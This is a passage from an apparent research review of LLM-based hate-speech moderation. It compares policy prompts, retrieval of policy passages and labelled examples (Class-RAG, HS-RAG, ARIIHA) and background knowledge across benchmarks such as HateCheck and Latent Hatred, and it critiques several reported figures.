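Two of the added clauses matter most for implicit hate. Under the first, hate speech can be expressed in indirect or coded language that uses irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The second exempts attacks on someone's character, ideas or opinions, even offensive ones. The next table shows how these clauses changed the error rates on two groups of HateCheck sentences. "Indirect hate" covers implied insults, hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and sentences that name the group in one clause and attack it in the next. "Harmless lookalikes" include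 negated hate, reclaimed slurs and replies that quote hate to condemn it.

| Model and error | No definition | Implicit-hate clause | Exception clause | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: indirect hate missed | 18.8% | 15.7% | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| Mistral: harmless lookalikes flagged | 34.8% | 28.4% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3: indirect hate missed | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3: harmless lookalikes flagged | 47.6% | 67.2% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
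| Flan-T5: indirect hate missed | 14.1% | 13.0% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| Flan-T5: harmless lookalikes flagged | 58.2% | 49.4% | 47.0% | 48.5% |

Telling Mistral that hate can be implicit reduced both its misses and its false alarms. Llama-3 already missed almost no hate without this clause, and with it the model flagged two-thirds of the harmless texts that resembled hate. The exception clause gave Mistral its lowest rate of false alarms, but Mistral then missed more than a quarter of the implicit hate.

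The definitions with these clauses also listed characteristics such as race and religion, so the clauses may not account for the whole change. HateCheck's sentences are easier to detect than much real implicit hate. Still, it makes sense for a platform to add the implicit-hate clause if its model misses indirect attacks. If the model already flags too much, the clause will probably make it worse.

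### The whole policy or parts of it

A platform can put its entire policy in every prompt or retrieve the passages that seem relevant to each post. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) studied prompts that contain the policy for every category. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. The categories included hate, self-harm and "not violating".

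The team rewrote the policy in several styles with nearly the same meaning. A version with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest. Switching between plain text, XML, YAML and JSON also changed the results. A version with altered punctuation scored 78.90% and a concise one 78.97%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the two prompts gave different answers to some of the same requests, so a small edit to the policy's style or punctuation could change the decision on a user's post. Two prompts that each get 21% of requests wrong could in principle disagree on as many as 42% of them.

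Retrieval makes this harder to control, because the amount and style of policy text in the prompt change from post to post. A platform with one fixed prompt can at least test that prompt thoroughly.

Adding policy text can improve a model's decisions. When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy, average accuracy rose, although the effect varied between categories. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes software that researches a topic online and expands a short definition into an organised policy. Compared with the definition alone, the longer policy raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 with Qwen2.5 7B. In 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti found that models tended to "lose the plot" in long instructions. That was a good reason to retrieve only parts of a policy, but it is probably a weaker reason with current models.

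Some of their writing advice also works badly with retrieval. They suggest defining a term such as "protected class" once and then using it as shorthand. They also suggest putting the categories in a deliberate order, because a model tends to choose the first one that fits. When software splits the policy into passages, the model may receive a passage that uses the term without the one that defines it, and the search determines the order of the categories.

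Mazzoni and Failla compared the two approaches on sentences from *HateModerate* (2023), a dataset built around the 41 hate speech guidelines that Facebook listed in November 2022. The guidelines range from dehumanisation and violence in the most severe tier to stereotyping and contempt in lower ones. The Jev model had to decide whether each of 3,302 sentences violated a guideline and, if so, which one. In both versions, it received five similar past examples with their decisions. One version also gave it all 41 guidelines, while the other gave it only those that the examples had violated.

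| Rules in the prompt | Violations caught | Flagged sentences that were violations | Violations matched to the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 96.5% | 72.9% | 54.3% |
| Only those retrieved | 90.3% | 76.8% | 44.1% |

When given only the retrieved rules instead of all of them, Jev raised fewer false alarms but missed more violations and was worse at naming the rule violated. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no decision was nearly the same, at 78.1% with the retrieved rules and 76.6% with all the rules.

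Mazzoni and Failla also tested a version in which the examples named the rules but the prompt left out the rules' text. Accuracy was 78.2%, and Jev matched 44.1% of violations to the right rule, so adding the retrieved rule text made almost no difference. The rules' names may already have conveyed most of their content.

A model can have the complete policy and still classify implicit hostility poorly. Lu and colleagues tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on posts about conflict between men and women, giving it the policy and having it sort the posts into four risk levels. Its recall, averaged over the levels, was 49.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. After a policy revision added four kinds of exemption, average recall fell to 46.1%, and recall on medium-risk posts fell from 53.0% to 43.5%. The tests didn't include a run without the policy, so having it may still have improved the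 model's decisions.

### The Contextual Policy Engine

Willats and colleagues ran the most direct test of retrieving policy passages for hate speech, using an engine made by their employer, Contextual AI. The company's safety experts wrote a detailed policy with definitions, explanations and borderline examples. The engine splits the policy into passages, searches them by embedding and reranks the results. A version of Llama 3.3 that the company trained to rely on supplied documents then labels the post "Within Policy" or "Out of Policy", names the policy category and the target, and writes an explanation. For the sentence "Muslims belong in a zoo", it gave the category as dehumanisation and the target as a religious group.

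In spring 2025 the team compared the engine with three moderation services, each tested in two settings, one covering any harmful category and the other only the hate categories. The first experiment used HateCheck. For the second, the team added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters) to HateCheck's templates, producing 1,380 cases, 1,062 of them hateful. They also added these three groups to the engine's list of protected identities and changed nothing in the other systems. The last row of the table gives calculated results for a system that flags everything.

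| System | F1 on HateCheck | Harmless HateCheck cases flagged (of 1,165) | F1 on the added groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Policy Engine | 0.988 | 43 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI, hate categories | 0.996 | 23 | 0.923 |
| OpenAI, default | 0.925 | 413 | 0.968 |
| Llama Guard 3, default | 0.936 | 61 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard 3, hate category | 0.887 | 31 | 0.420 |
| Perspective, default | 0.864 | 521 | 0.771 |
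| Perspective, identity attacks | 0.851 | 249 | 0.143 |
| Flagging everything | 0.815 | 1,165 | 0.870 |

On HateCheck, the engine was slightly less accurate than OpenAI's hate categories, and both were close to the maximum. Perspective did barely better than flagging everything, and the comparison with it is dated because Perspective is now deprecated (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*).

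One of the engine's printed counts must be wrong. Willats and colleagues list 2,529 hateful cases caught and 171 missed, a total of 2,700, but the test had only 2,563 hateful cases. These counts also conflict with the stated recall of 0.993. A count of 17 missed cases would match the printed precision, recall, F1 and accuracy, so 171 is probably a misprint. Even with that correction, another 17 hateful cases are unaccounted for. If the engine missed those as well, its recall was 0.987 and its F1 was 0.985, which would not change the ranking.

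The comparison in the second experiment was uneven, though its results seem more favourable, because only the engine had received a policy that protected the new groups. Perspective's score of 0.143 mostly reflects a definition that doesn't cover Trump voters, so it is a poor measure of how well the service detects hate. Even so, the engine had the highest score for only one group, furries, with 0.979 against 0.963 for OpenAI's default. OpenAI's default scored higher on Trump voters (0.970 against 0.947), and its hate categories did slightly better on homeless people (0.994 against 0.990). OpenAI's default may score well by flagging abuse against anyone, since it also flagged 413 harmless cases in HateCheck.

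The third experiment tested whether the engine would stop protecting a group. Each time, the team removed one of the three new groups from the policy, relabelled the attacks on it as acceptable and ran the engine again.

| Policy | Attacks on Trump voters caught | Attacks on furries caught | Attacks on homeless people caught | Posts about the exempt group passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three protected | 94.1% | 98.6% | 98.9% | – |
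| Trump voters exempt | – | 97.7% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Furries exempt | 86.4% | – | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Homeless people exempt | 85.0% | 98.0% | – | 98.5% |

The engine followed each exemption almost perfectly, but it became worse at catching attacks on Trump voters when the team exempted another group. Out of 354 such attacks, it missed 21 under the original policy, 48 with furries exempt and 53 with homeless people exempt. With furries exempt, the share of harmless posts about Trump voters that it allowed also fell, from 84.9% to 75.5%.

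Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terminology in the policy caused the drop. Retrieval could also be responsible, since editing a passage changes its embedding and may change which passages the engine returns for other groups. Some of the drop could be ordinary variation between runs, and the team reports no repeats that would rule this out. Whatever the cause, a platform that edits its rule on one group should retest the system on the others.

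These experiments show that a system with retrieval can follow an edited list of protected groups, but they can't show that retrieval made it more accurate. Testing that would require running the same language model once with no policy and once with the whole policy in the prompt. Cases built from HateCheck's templates are also poor evidence on implicit hate.

### When the policy is silent or the search misses the rule

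Willats and colleagues warn that the system can't correctly classify a case the policy doesn't cover, however capable the model is, and that a search through a long policy may not find the relevant section. In both situations, the model gets a prompt without a rule against the post. If the prompt contains the whole policy, a missing rule at least means that the platform didn't write one.

If the policy search for the suitcase post returned the rule that allows criticism of immigration law but missed the rule against takeover claims, a model that followed its instructions carefully would allow the post. It might flag the post if it relied instead on what it learned about hate speech in training, but then the retrieved policy would not have helped.

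The effect on recall depends on how often the search succeeds. If the search finds the right rule for a share r of violating posts, and the model catches a share a of them with the rule and b without it, then

recall = r · a + (1 − r) · b

A hypothetical model catches 90% of violations when given the right rule, 40% without it, and 82% when given the whole policy. Retrieval would then give higher recall than supplying the whole policy only if the search found the right rule more than 84% of the time.

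Mazzoni and Failla measured how often retrieval found the right rule for Reddit comments, where each community has its own rules. For each comment, they retrieved the five most similar past comments from the same community and gave the model only the rules that those comments had broken. The right rule was among them for 29.2% of the 72 comments that had broken a hate speech rule, and for 51.6% of those that had broken a civility rule. Searching the text of the rules directly might work better, but implicit hate would still be difficult, as in the suitcase example.

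Policies often don't address reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang used 300 posts containing three such slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the relevant community. Llama Guard 3's hate policy forbids demeaning people for characteristics such as race but doesn't mention reclaimed use. The policy of ShieldGemma, a guardrail model from Google, lists racial slurs as a violation.

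When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had mostly become less likely to flag posts of either kind. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for real attacks. Because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, labelling every post as reclaimed would have given an F1 of about 0.74. Adding definitions to the prompts of general-purpose models raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat.

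A model may also fail to apply a clear rule that it has been given. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small models moderate 500 tweets, first without a policy and then with one that removes only explicit dehumanisation and allows merely offensive posts. With the policy, Llama-3.1-8B still removed 33% of the offensive tweets it had removed without it, and Mistral-7B still removed 18%. The baseline prompt, as printed in the paper, describes every input as a health claim, which may have distorted the first round of decisions.

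The Contextual Policy Engine followed its exemptions far more reliably, perhaps because its developers had trained the model to rely on documents. The choice of groups may also have helped, since many models already don't treat Trump voters or furries as protected. Removing protection from women or Muslims would be a harder test of whether the model follows the policy or its training.

Willats and colleagues recommend reviewing the system's decisions against the policy and filling any gaps. For this to work, the platform also has to record which passages the model received for each post. Otherwise, staff may write a rule that the policy already contains but the search failed to find.

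## Do retrieved labelled examples make the classifier more accurate?

A model usually classifies posts more accurately with a few labelled examples in its prompt than with none. Retrieving the examples most similar to each post adds a smaller, less reliable gain, and in some tests random examples did about as well. Retrieval helps most when the labelled set includes posts very similar to those in the test. Even then, a model fine-tuned on the same kind of labelled posts often scores higher.

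An example can show how moderators apply a rule to a real post, which a policy passage leaves open. In the prompt for the invented suitcase post, the rule forbids suggesting that immigrants are taking over. The past decision on the passport joke shows how indirect such a suggestion can be.

### Class-RAG

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Meta to check the text people type into image generators. Hate is one of its seven categories of harm, but the team doesn't report results for it separately.

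The library comes from CoPro, a public dataset of image prompts grouped by concept. For each concept, the team sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the most central prompt from each, then did the same for the unsafe ones. This left 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote an explanation for each label.

For each new prompt, the system computes an embedding and retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, so the classifier always receives examples of both labels. In one published case, the prompt describes a surgeon guiding a scalpel, and all four retrieved examples also describe surgeons. The two unsafe examples are worded almost the same as the safe ones but come with explanations about self-harm and violence.

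A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B then reads the examples and the prompt. In training, it learned to write "safe" or "unsafe" first, followed by the examples it relied on and a short justification. In use, the system stops after the first token and takes the probability of "unsafe" as the score. This saves time but means the model never writes a justification for a live decision.

The most useful comparison is with the same Llama model, fine-tuned on the same dataset but without retrieved examples. The table gives AUPRC. The "altered" rows are averages over the clean prompts and eight disguised versions of them, with changes such as typos, split words and lookalike characters.

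| Test prompts | No retrieval | Original library | Library with matching examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro, clean | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| CoPro, clean and altered | 0.908 | 0.938 | – |
| I2P++, clean | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| I2P++, clean and altered | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.677 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, clean | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, clean and altered | 0.803 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

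Retrieval had no room to improve the results on clean prompts from the familiar dataset. It helped with disguised text, most of all text with lookalike characters, where AUPRC rose from 0.697 to 0.805. On a second CoPro test, which was further from the training data, the average rose only from 0.915 to 0.920, and retrieval lowered the score for prompts with merged or split words.

The jump from 0.229 to 0.791 on I2P++ is the paper's most striking result, but it depends on adding examples to the library that came from the same sources as the test prompts and were labelled in the same way. Chen and colleagues split I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion into validation and test sets and built the new examples from the validation sets. I2P++ also combines unsafe image prompts with ordinary photo captions, which the team assumed were all safe, so a model could learn to separate much of the data by style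 alone. The paper's table lists the last I2P++ average as 0.912, but the nine rows it covers average 0.68, and the figure in the text is 0.677.

The original library may even have lowered Class-RAG's scores on unfamiliar prompts. In a separate experiment, Class-RAG scored 0.377 on clean I2P++ prompts with no examples and 0.229 with four examples from the original library. On Unsafe Diffusion, it scored 0.959 without examples and 0.917 with them. The model had learned to rely on its examples, and it also tended to follow them when the team reversed their labels. A platform that adds retrieval before it has relevant examples could make its classifier worse.

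A modest number of relevant examples can improve results considerably. Adding 212 to the library raised the I2P++ average from 0.235 to 0.501, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. Putting more examples in each prompt also raised the average, with diminishing gains, from 0.303 with none to 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. Storing more examples costs little, but putting more in the prompt makes every decision more expensive. Chen and colleagues estimate that a library update takes effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

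### HS-RAG and its cache

Class-RAG's classifier was trained on CoPro before it received any retrieved text. In *RAG and Recall*, Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) tested whether retrieval could replace that training, using real hate speech in English, French and Arabic. Their system, HS-RAG, searches a library of about 18,000 labelled posts per language and 1,093 Wikipedia documents. An untuned Llama 3 8B then uses the results to classify each post as "Hateful" or "Non-hateful".

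The first three columns give weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. The last column gives F1 on the hateful Arabic posts alone.

| System | English | French | Arabic | Arabic, hateful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Zero-shot" Llama 3 | 0.640 | 0.598 | 0.453 | – |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.939 | 0.00 |
| HS-RAG | 0.692 | 0.762 | 0.892 | 0.18 |
| HS-RAG with a cache | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.910 | 0.23 |

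HS-RAG scores higher than the zero-shot baseline but lower than fine-tuning in every language. The Arabic scores are misleading, however, because the fine-tuned model classified 95.9% of the posts correctly by labelling almost all of them harmless. This suggests that only about 4% were hateful. HS-RAG found some of the hateful posts, but its F1 of about 0.2 is far too low for a platform to depend on.

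The zero-shot baseline is also much weaker than its name suggests. Mnassri and colleagues attached an untrained classification layer to the model instead of prompting it, so its answers were close to arbitrary. Beating this baseline doesn't show that retrieval helped, and they didn't test the same prompt without retrieved text. The prompt probably makes implicit hate harder to detect, since it instructs the model to be strict and flag only a clear attack on an identity group.

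The cached version tries to save work. It stores each post with the answer the model gave, and when a new post is similar enough to a stored one, it returns the old answer without searching the library or running the model. "Similar enough" means an angular distance below 0.9. The software they used calculates this distance as

distance = √(2 · (1 − cosine similarity))

so the rule accepts any pair with a cosine similarity above about 0.6. That is a loose match. In the invented search results for the suitcase post, the post about the Lisbon family who brought cake had a similarity of 0.74. If that post were in the cache, the suitcase post would inherit its label, "not hateful".

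Mnassri and colleagues report separate accuracies for cached and fresh answers, but these figures can't be accuracies and appear to be error rates. They are 70% for cached answers and 33% for fresh ones in English, 48% and 23% in French, and 8% and 13% in Arabic. The French system took 28.1% of its answers from the cache, so the two French figures combine to 30%, but its overall accuracy was 70.2%. In all three languages, the figures combine almost exactly to the system's error rate. If they are error rates, cached answers were wrong about twice as often as fresh ones in English and French, and less often in Arabic. That would explain why the cache lowered French accuracy from 75.9% to 70.2% and raised Arabic accuracy from 85.9% to 88.8%. It made almost no difference in English because it supplied only 1% of the answers.

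### ARIIHA, a direct test on implicit hate

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tested example retrieval on the Latent Hatred dataset, drawing the examples from its training tweets. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the classifier and did not fine-tune it. Their method, ARIIHA, chooses between two sets of eight examples.

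One set contains the eight tweets with the highest BM25 scores. The other gives priority to tweets about the same target group. The model first predicts the target of any tweet that has none recorded. The system then takes examples with exactly the same target, followed by examples with a similar target, and fills any remaining places by BM25 score. For a tweet about "white Jews", for instance, it found one exact match and two tweets about Jews, then added five by BM25 score.

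Matching examples to the new tweet by target group makes sense because, if the examples have different labels, the group's name alone can't account for the difference. But the matched tweets may otherwise have little in common with the new one, and a wrong guess about the target makes the search return tweets about the wrong group.

ARIIHA therefore starts with the same-target set and switches to the BM25 set if the same-target examples have low BM25 scores and the model has taken a shortcut, meaning that its explanation rests on a quoted phrase of one to three words. The system can check for a shortcut only after the model has classified the tweet. Kim and Lee tuned the score threshold on a separate part of the dataset, and 10 worked best.

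| Examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged | Over-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | 76.0% | 34.0% | 17.6 |
| Eight at random | 0.705 | 75.7% | 32.1% | 16.0 |
| Eight by BM25 | 0.738 | 74.7% | 25.6% | 10.0 |
| Eight, same target first | 0.734 | 73.4% | 25.3% | 8.9 |
| ARIIHA | 0.768 | 77.7% | 22.6% | 9.4 |

Kim and Lee measure over-sensitivity as recall minus precision on the hateful class, in percentage points. The difference is large when a model catches hate by flagging many tweets, including harmless ones. This measure is imperfect because a model that missed half the hate and was wrong about half its flags would score zero. The share of harmless tweets flagged is easier to interpret, and it fell by a third, from 34.0% to 22.6%.

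Almost all of the gain came from reducing these false alarms. ARIIHA caught only 1.7 percentage points more of the hateful tweets than the model did with no examples, and BM25 retrieval alone caught slightly fewer. This experiment therefore gives little sign that retrieval helps a model recognise hate it would otherwise miss, as it is supposed to. The hateful class also included explicit hate. The printed scores imply that about 39% of the test tweets were hateful, which matches the combined share of implicit and explicit tweets in Latent Hatred.

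The switch between the two sets of examples needs replication, because Kim and Lee tested it with one model on one dataset. The sets score 0.738 and 0.734 on their own, and switching between them raises the score to 0.768. Always picking whichever set led to the right answer would raise it to 0.799, so the switch captures half of the possible gain. But when Kim and Lee removed either of the switch's two conditions, the score dropped to about 0.738, no better than BM25 retrieval alone. It is surprising that the conditions help this much together when each achieves almost nothing alone.

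In the same paper, Flan-T5 large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on explanations as well as labels, did better than ARIIHA, with an F1 of 0.767 and an accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 0.727 and 77.5%. ARIIHA beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 large on F1 (0.716) but not on accuracy (80.1%).

Kim and Lee also point to a lead of more than 30 points over a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, which had an F1 of only 0.424. Their zero-shot prompt works out to 0.661 on the hateful class, so most of that lead is due to the step-by-step prompt's poor performance.

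### Does it matter which examples the model sees?

In Kim and Lee's study, BM25 retrieval scored about three points higher than random examples. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) found a much smaller difference in a larger comparison in German, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*. They had four models decide whether tweets might amount to the crimes of insult or defamation. These crimes differ from hate speech in that the victim can be any individual, but identifying them also depends on exactly what a rule prohibits. About 13% of the 3,263 tweets counted as criminally relevant. Each prompt that included examples had eight, normally four of each label.

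| Model | No examples | Random | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.709 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.532 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.551 | 0.595 | 0.583 | 0.579 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.240 | 0.388 | 0.430 | 0.438 |
| Average macro-F1 | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.575 | 0.583 |

Including any examples raised the average by 0.075, and choosing them by embedding raised it by only another 0.013. For Qwen, both search methods did worse than choosing examples at random.

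The proportion of labels among the examples mattered more than the search method. When Gnadt and colleagues replaced the even mix with the dataset's own proportions, which made most examples harmless, macro-F1 for the smaller Gemma rose from 0.571 to 0.677, but the share of criminally relevant tweets it detected fell from 80% to 52%. The mix of labels in the prompt seems to work much like a cut-off for flagging posts, so a system that retrieves the most similar examples may shift its cut-off from post to post.

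A good fixed set of examples can match or beat retrieval. The team drew 30 random sets of eight examples, tried each on 300 labelled posts and kept the best. Gemma-4 26B scored 0.754 with that set and at most 0.733 with retrieval in the main comparison. When the team put the criminally relevant examples first, retrieval averaged 0.740 over the two mixes of labels. The 300 posts seem to come from the same labelled collection as the test posts, which may slightly inflate the fixed set's score. Still, the approach is attractive because the prompt stays the same for every post, and a platform can test it properly.

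Fine-tuning scored slightly higher here too. The fine-tuned small Gemma scored 0.74 on the competition's hidden test, and the large Gemma with retrieved examples scored 0.72. In cross-validation, however, the fine-tuned model missed 57% of the criminally relevant tweets, while the large prompted model missed only 26% but raised many more false alarms. The large model is probably the better choice for picking out posts for human review.

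A stronger model didn't remove the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when given only the names of the offences, and 0.716 when given retrieved examples and the legal test broken into steps. The team added both at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the examples alone.

On Bluesky posts, using similar examples made models wrongly flag more harmless posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared three ways of choosing ten examples for each label: at random, the most typical posts for that label, or the posts most similar to the new one. Across ten models, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged was 17.2% with random examples, 13.6% with typical ones and 28.7% with similar ones. In many of the extra errors, the models labelled harmless posts "rude".

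The choice of harmless examples may explain part of this. They came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, so an ordinary user's post probably looked more like the rule-breaking examples than the harmless ones. Retrieving the two nearest safe examples, as Class-RAG does, is a better design if the library contains harmless posts that resemble violations.

Gemini 3.5, the strongest model, was much less affected. It flagged under 6% of a random sample of posts whichever examples it received, while Llama 4 flagged 23.1% with typical examples and 49.2% with similar ones. Human annotators judged fewer than 3% of these posts unsafe. Even Gemini 3.5 did no better with examples than with instructions. Its F1 was 0.59 with typical examples and 0.60 with the full written policy, and the examples cost 2.7 times as much. For GPT-5.6, the examples cost 32 times as much, partly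 because many of them contained images.

Retrieval seems to help more on some related tasks. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit promotion, selecting examples with BM25 or embeddings beat selecting them at random at nearly every number of examples. The advantage was larger when the model had to name the category instead of answering yes or no. Sun and Zhang's live system fits this pattern, since its 25-point lead over random notes was in naming one of up to 94 categories. Random examples will seldom include the right category when there are dozens, whereas any balanced set includes both labels when there are only two. Advertisers also tend to repeat their wording, so close matches are easier to find for their posts than for allusions.

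### Similar topic, different intent

Search methods find posts on the same subject, but classification depends on what the writer means. Subject is most often a poor guide to meaning in implicit hate. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (Kulkarni, Masud et al., 2023) compared the vocabulary of hateful and harmless posts using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both classes use every word equally often. The divergence was 0.347 in an older dataset collected by searching for hateful terms, but only 0.122 in Latent Hatred. A word-based search of Latent Hatred will find tweets on the right subject, but the words they share are weak evidence of whether they are hateful.

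Kim and Lee's examples show that a retrieved tweet can have little in common with the one being classified beyond mentioning the same group. For a tweet about Hindus and Sikhs in Afghanistan facing discrimination, the system retrieved one about an Indian election, apparently because both mention Hindus. The model correctly classified the first tweet as harmless, but the example can't have helped much. For "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", the system retrieved a hateful tweet that mentioned refugees. The example's label was correct for the new tweet too, but the model classified the new tweet as a personal opinion rather than hate speech.

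In this experiment, choosing examples by embedding worked slightly worse than choosing them by shared words, although embeddings should do better. With eight examples, macro-F1 was 0.723 using a general-purpose embedding model and 0.738 using BM25, which matches words. The model also caught more of the hate with the BM25 examples (74.7% against 71.1%). General embeddings can place two tweets about immigration close together even if one is a news report and the other a sneer. However, Gnadt and colleagues found that embeddings beat BM25 for three of their four models. None of these differences is large, so a platform should probably test both methods on its own posts.

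The weakness is easiest to see when the nearest neighbours decide by themselves. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes a vote in which each retrieved meme counts for its own label, weighted by its similarity:

score = σ(Σ ± similarity)

Hateful neighbours add to the total, harmless ones subtract from it, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A simple vote would let the suitcase post through, and so would a weighted one. The passport joke contributes +0.66, the Lisbon family −0.74 and the holiday luggage −0.70, which gives a total of −0.78 and a score of 0.31. Such a vote works only if training has first separated the embeddings of hateful and harmless items. Contrastive learning does this by pulling items with the same label together and pushing items with different labels apart.

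In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) adapted large embedding models to detecting implicit hate. They removed the explicit tweets from Latent Hatred, added a small classifier on top of each embedding model and trained the two together. They also tried training only the classifier and leaving the embeddings unchanged. The table gives macro-F1 for NV-Embed, a 7-billion-parameter model. All training was on Latent Hatred. SBIC contains social media posts with biased implications, DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool a classifier, and ToxiGen contains statements about minorities that a language model generated.

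| Method | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 0.806 | 0.679 | 0.631 | 0.645 |
| NV-Embed, embeddings unchanged | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.766 |
| NV-Embed, specialised | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.726 | 0.848 |

On Latent Hatred, specialising the embeddings made little difference, and a smaller model, Jasper, did slightly better at 0.817. The gains on the other three datasets were much larger. The unchanged embeddings already did well, so they must contain a lot of information about intent that a trained classifier can pick out. Cosine similarity can't do that because it isn't trained to separate the differences that matter for hate from those that don't.

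Specialised embeddings are still very sensitive to the name of a group. Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifier gave "Muslims are stupid" a hate probability of 0.68 and "Muslims are superior" 0.71, but "They are stupid" only 0.41. The model also tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful ones about the American alt-right, some of which require background knowledge to understand.

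Cheremetiev and colleagues used these embeddings to classify posts, not to choose examples for a prompt, so it is still unknown whether using the embeddings would lead to better examples. The embeddings may need further training first, because in the meme study nearest-neighbour voting worked much better after contrastive learning than after ordinary classifier training.

### Hate, or one dataset's labels?

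Kim and Lee took both their library and their test tweets from Latent Hatred. The retrieved examples could therefore teach the model what that dataset's annotators counted as hate, without making it any better at recognising hate elsewhere. With examples, the model caught about as much hate as before and flagged far fewer harmless tweets, as one would expect if it had learned which hostile-sounding tweets the annotators did not count as hate.

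Some of those tweets have doubtful labels. Cheremetiev and colleagues cite one, labelled harmless, that equates support for diversity with brainwashing white people into accepting their own destruction. If a system retrieved it for a similar tweet, the model might copy the "harmless" label. The model's score on Latent Hatred could go up while it became worse at detecting white grievance.

Labels differ enough between datasets for this to matter. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained E5, a smaller embedding model, on SBIC, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.867 on that dataset but 0.587 on Latent Hatred. The two datasets differ in their posts as well as their labels, so the drop has more than one cause. Kim and Lee did not test retrieval across datasets, such as by searching SBIC for examples to help classify tweets from Latent Hatred.

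For a platform, part of the purpose of retrieval is to teach the model how its own moderators interpret its policy, so it may want the model to follow their past decisions closely. The published gains should carry over best to a platform whose library of examples is recent and drawn from its own posts, and less well to one that uses a public dataset.

Another way to measure what the language model adds is to classify texts without it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) compares the model with a direct vote among the same retrieved examples. Gnadt and colleagues made a rougher comparison, giving each German tweet the label of the training tweet with the most similar words. This scored 0.644, higher than the best results of Qwen3.5 9B (0.636) and EuroLLM 22B (0.474) in the main comparison, where each prompt had an even mix of labels in random order. However, Qwen reached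 0.704 with a different order of retrieved examples, and EuroLLM reached 0.663 with a different mix of labels. Copying the nearest tweet's label also caught only 36% of the criminally relevant tweets, while Gemma-4 26B caught 74%.

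## Does background knowledge help with coded and allusive hate?

Background context helps when a post depends on a fact the model hasn't learned, such as the meaning of a recent coded term, but adds little when the model has already learned it. In the most complete comparison on Latent Hatred, the best form of context raised macro-F1 by three points, and some other forms lowered it.

The missing fact is usually an event, a stereotype or the meaning of a term. In the suitcase example, the slang note supplies a meaning. One tweet in Latent Hatred contains the warning "charlottesville was just the beginning", which sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't heard of the white supremacist rally there in August 2017. Other posts rely on an unstated stereotype, such as the idea that immigrants are invaders.

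### Early attempts with databases and Wikipedia

ElSherief and colleagues tried adding background knowledge to a hate speech classifier in Latent Hatred (2021). They matched words and short phrases in each tweet to entries in two databases: Wikidata, which holds facts about people, places and things, and ConceptNet, which holds everyday associations between words. The classifier received BERT's representation of the tweet plus 200 or 300 numbers representing the matching entries, rather than the facts as text. Its F1 for telling implicit hate from harmless tweets was 0.699 with Wikidata and 0.693 with ConceptNet.

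This kind of matching often misses what a tweet alludes to. About half of the tweets matched a Wikidata entry, and none matched more than one. Over 99% matched something in ConceptNet, but mostly because ConceptNet covers ordinary words. For the suitcase post, it would probably supply associations with luggage and relatives, which have nothing to do with the intended meaning.

In *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Lin used entity linking, which matches names in a text to encyclopedia entries. The system added the first two sentences of the matching Wikipedia article to the tweet, embedded the combined text and classified it with a small neural network. F1 for separating hate from harmless tweets rose from 65% to 75%. But F1 for naming the type of implicit hate fell from 52% to 41%, with drops in all six types. F1 for irony fell from 33% to 20%, perhaps because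 knowing who someone is doesn't reveal whether the writer is being sarcastic.

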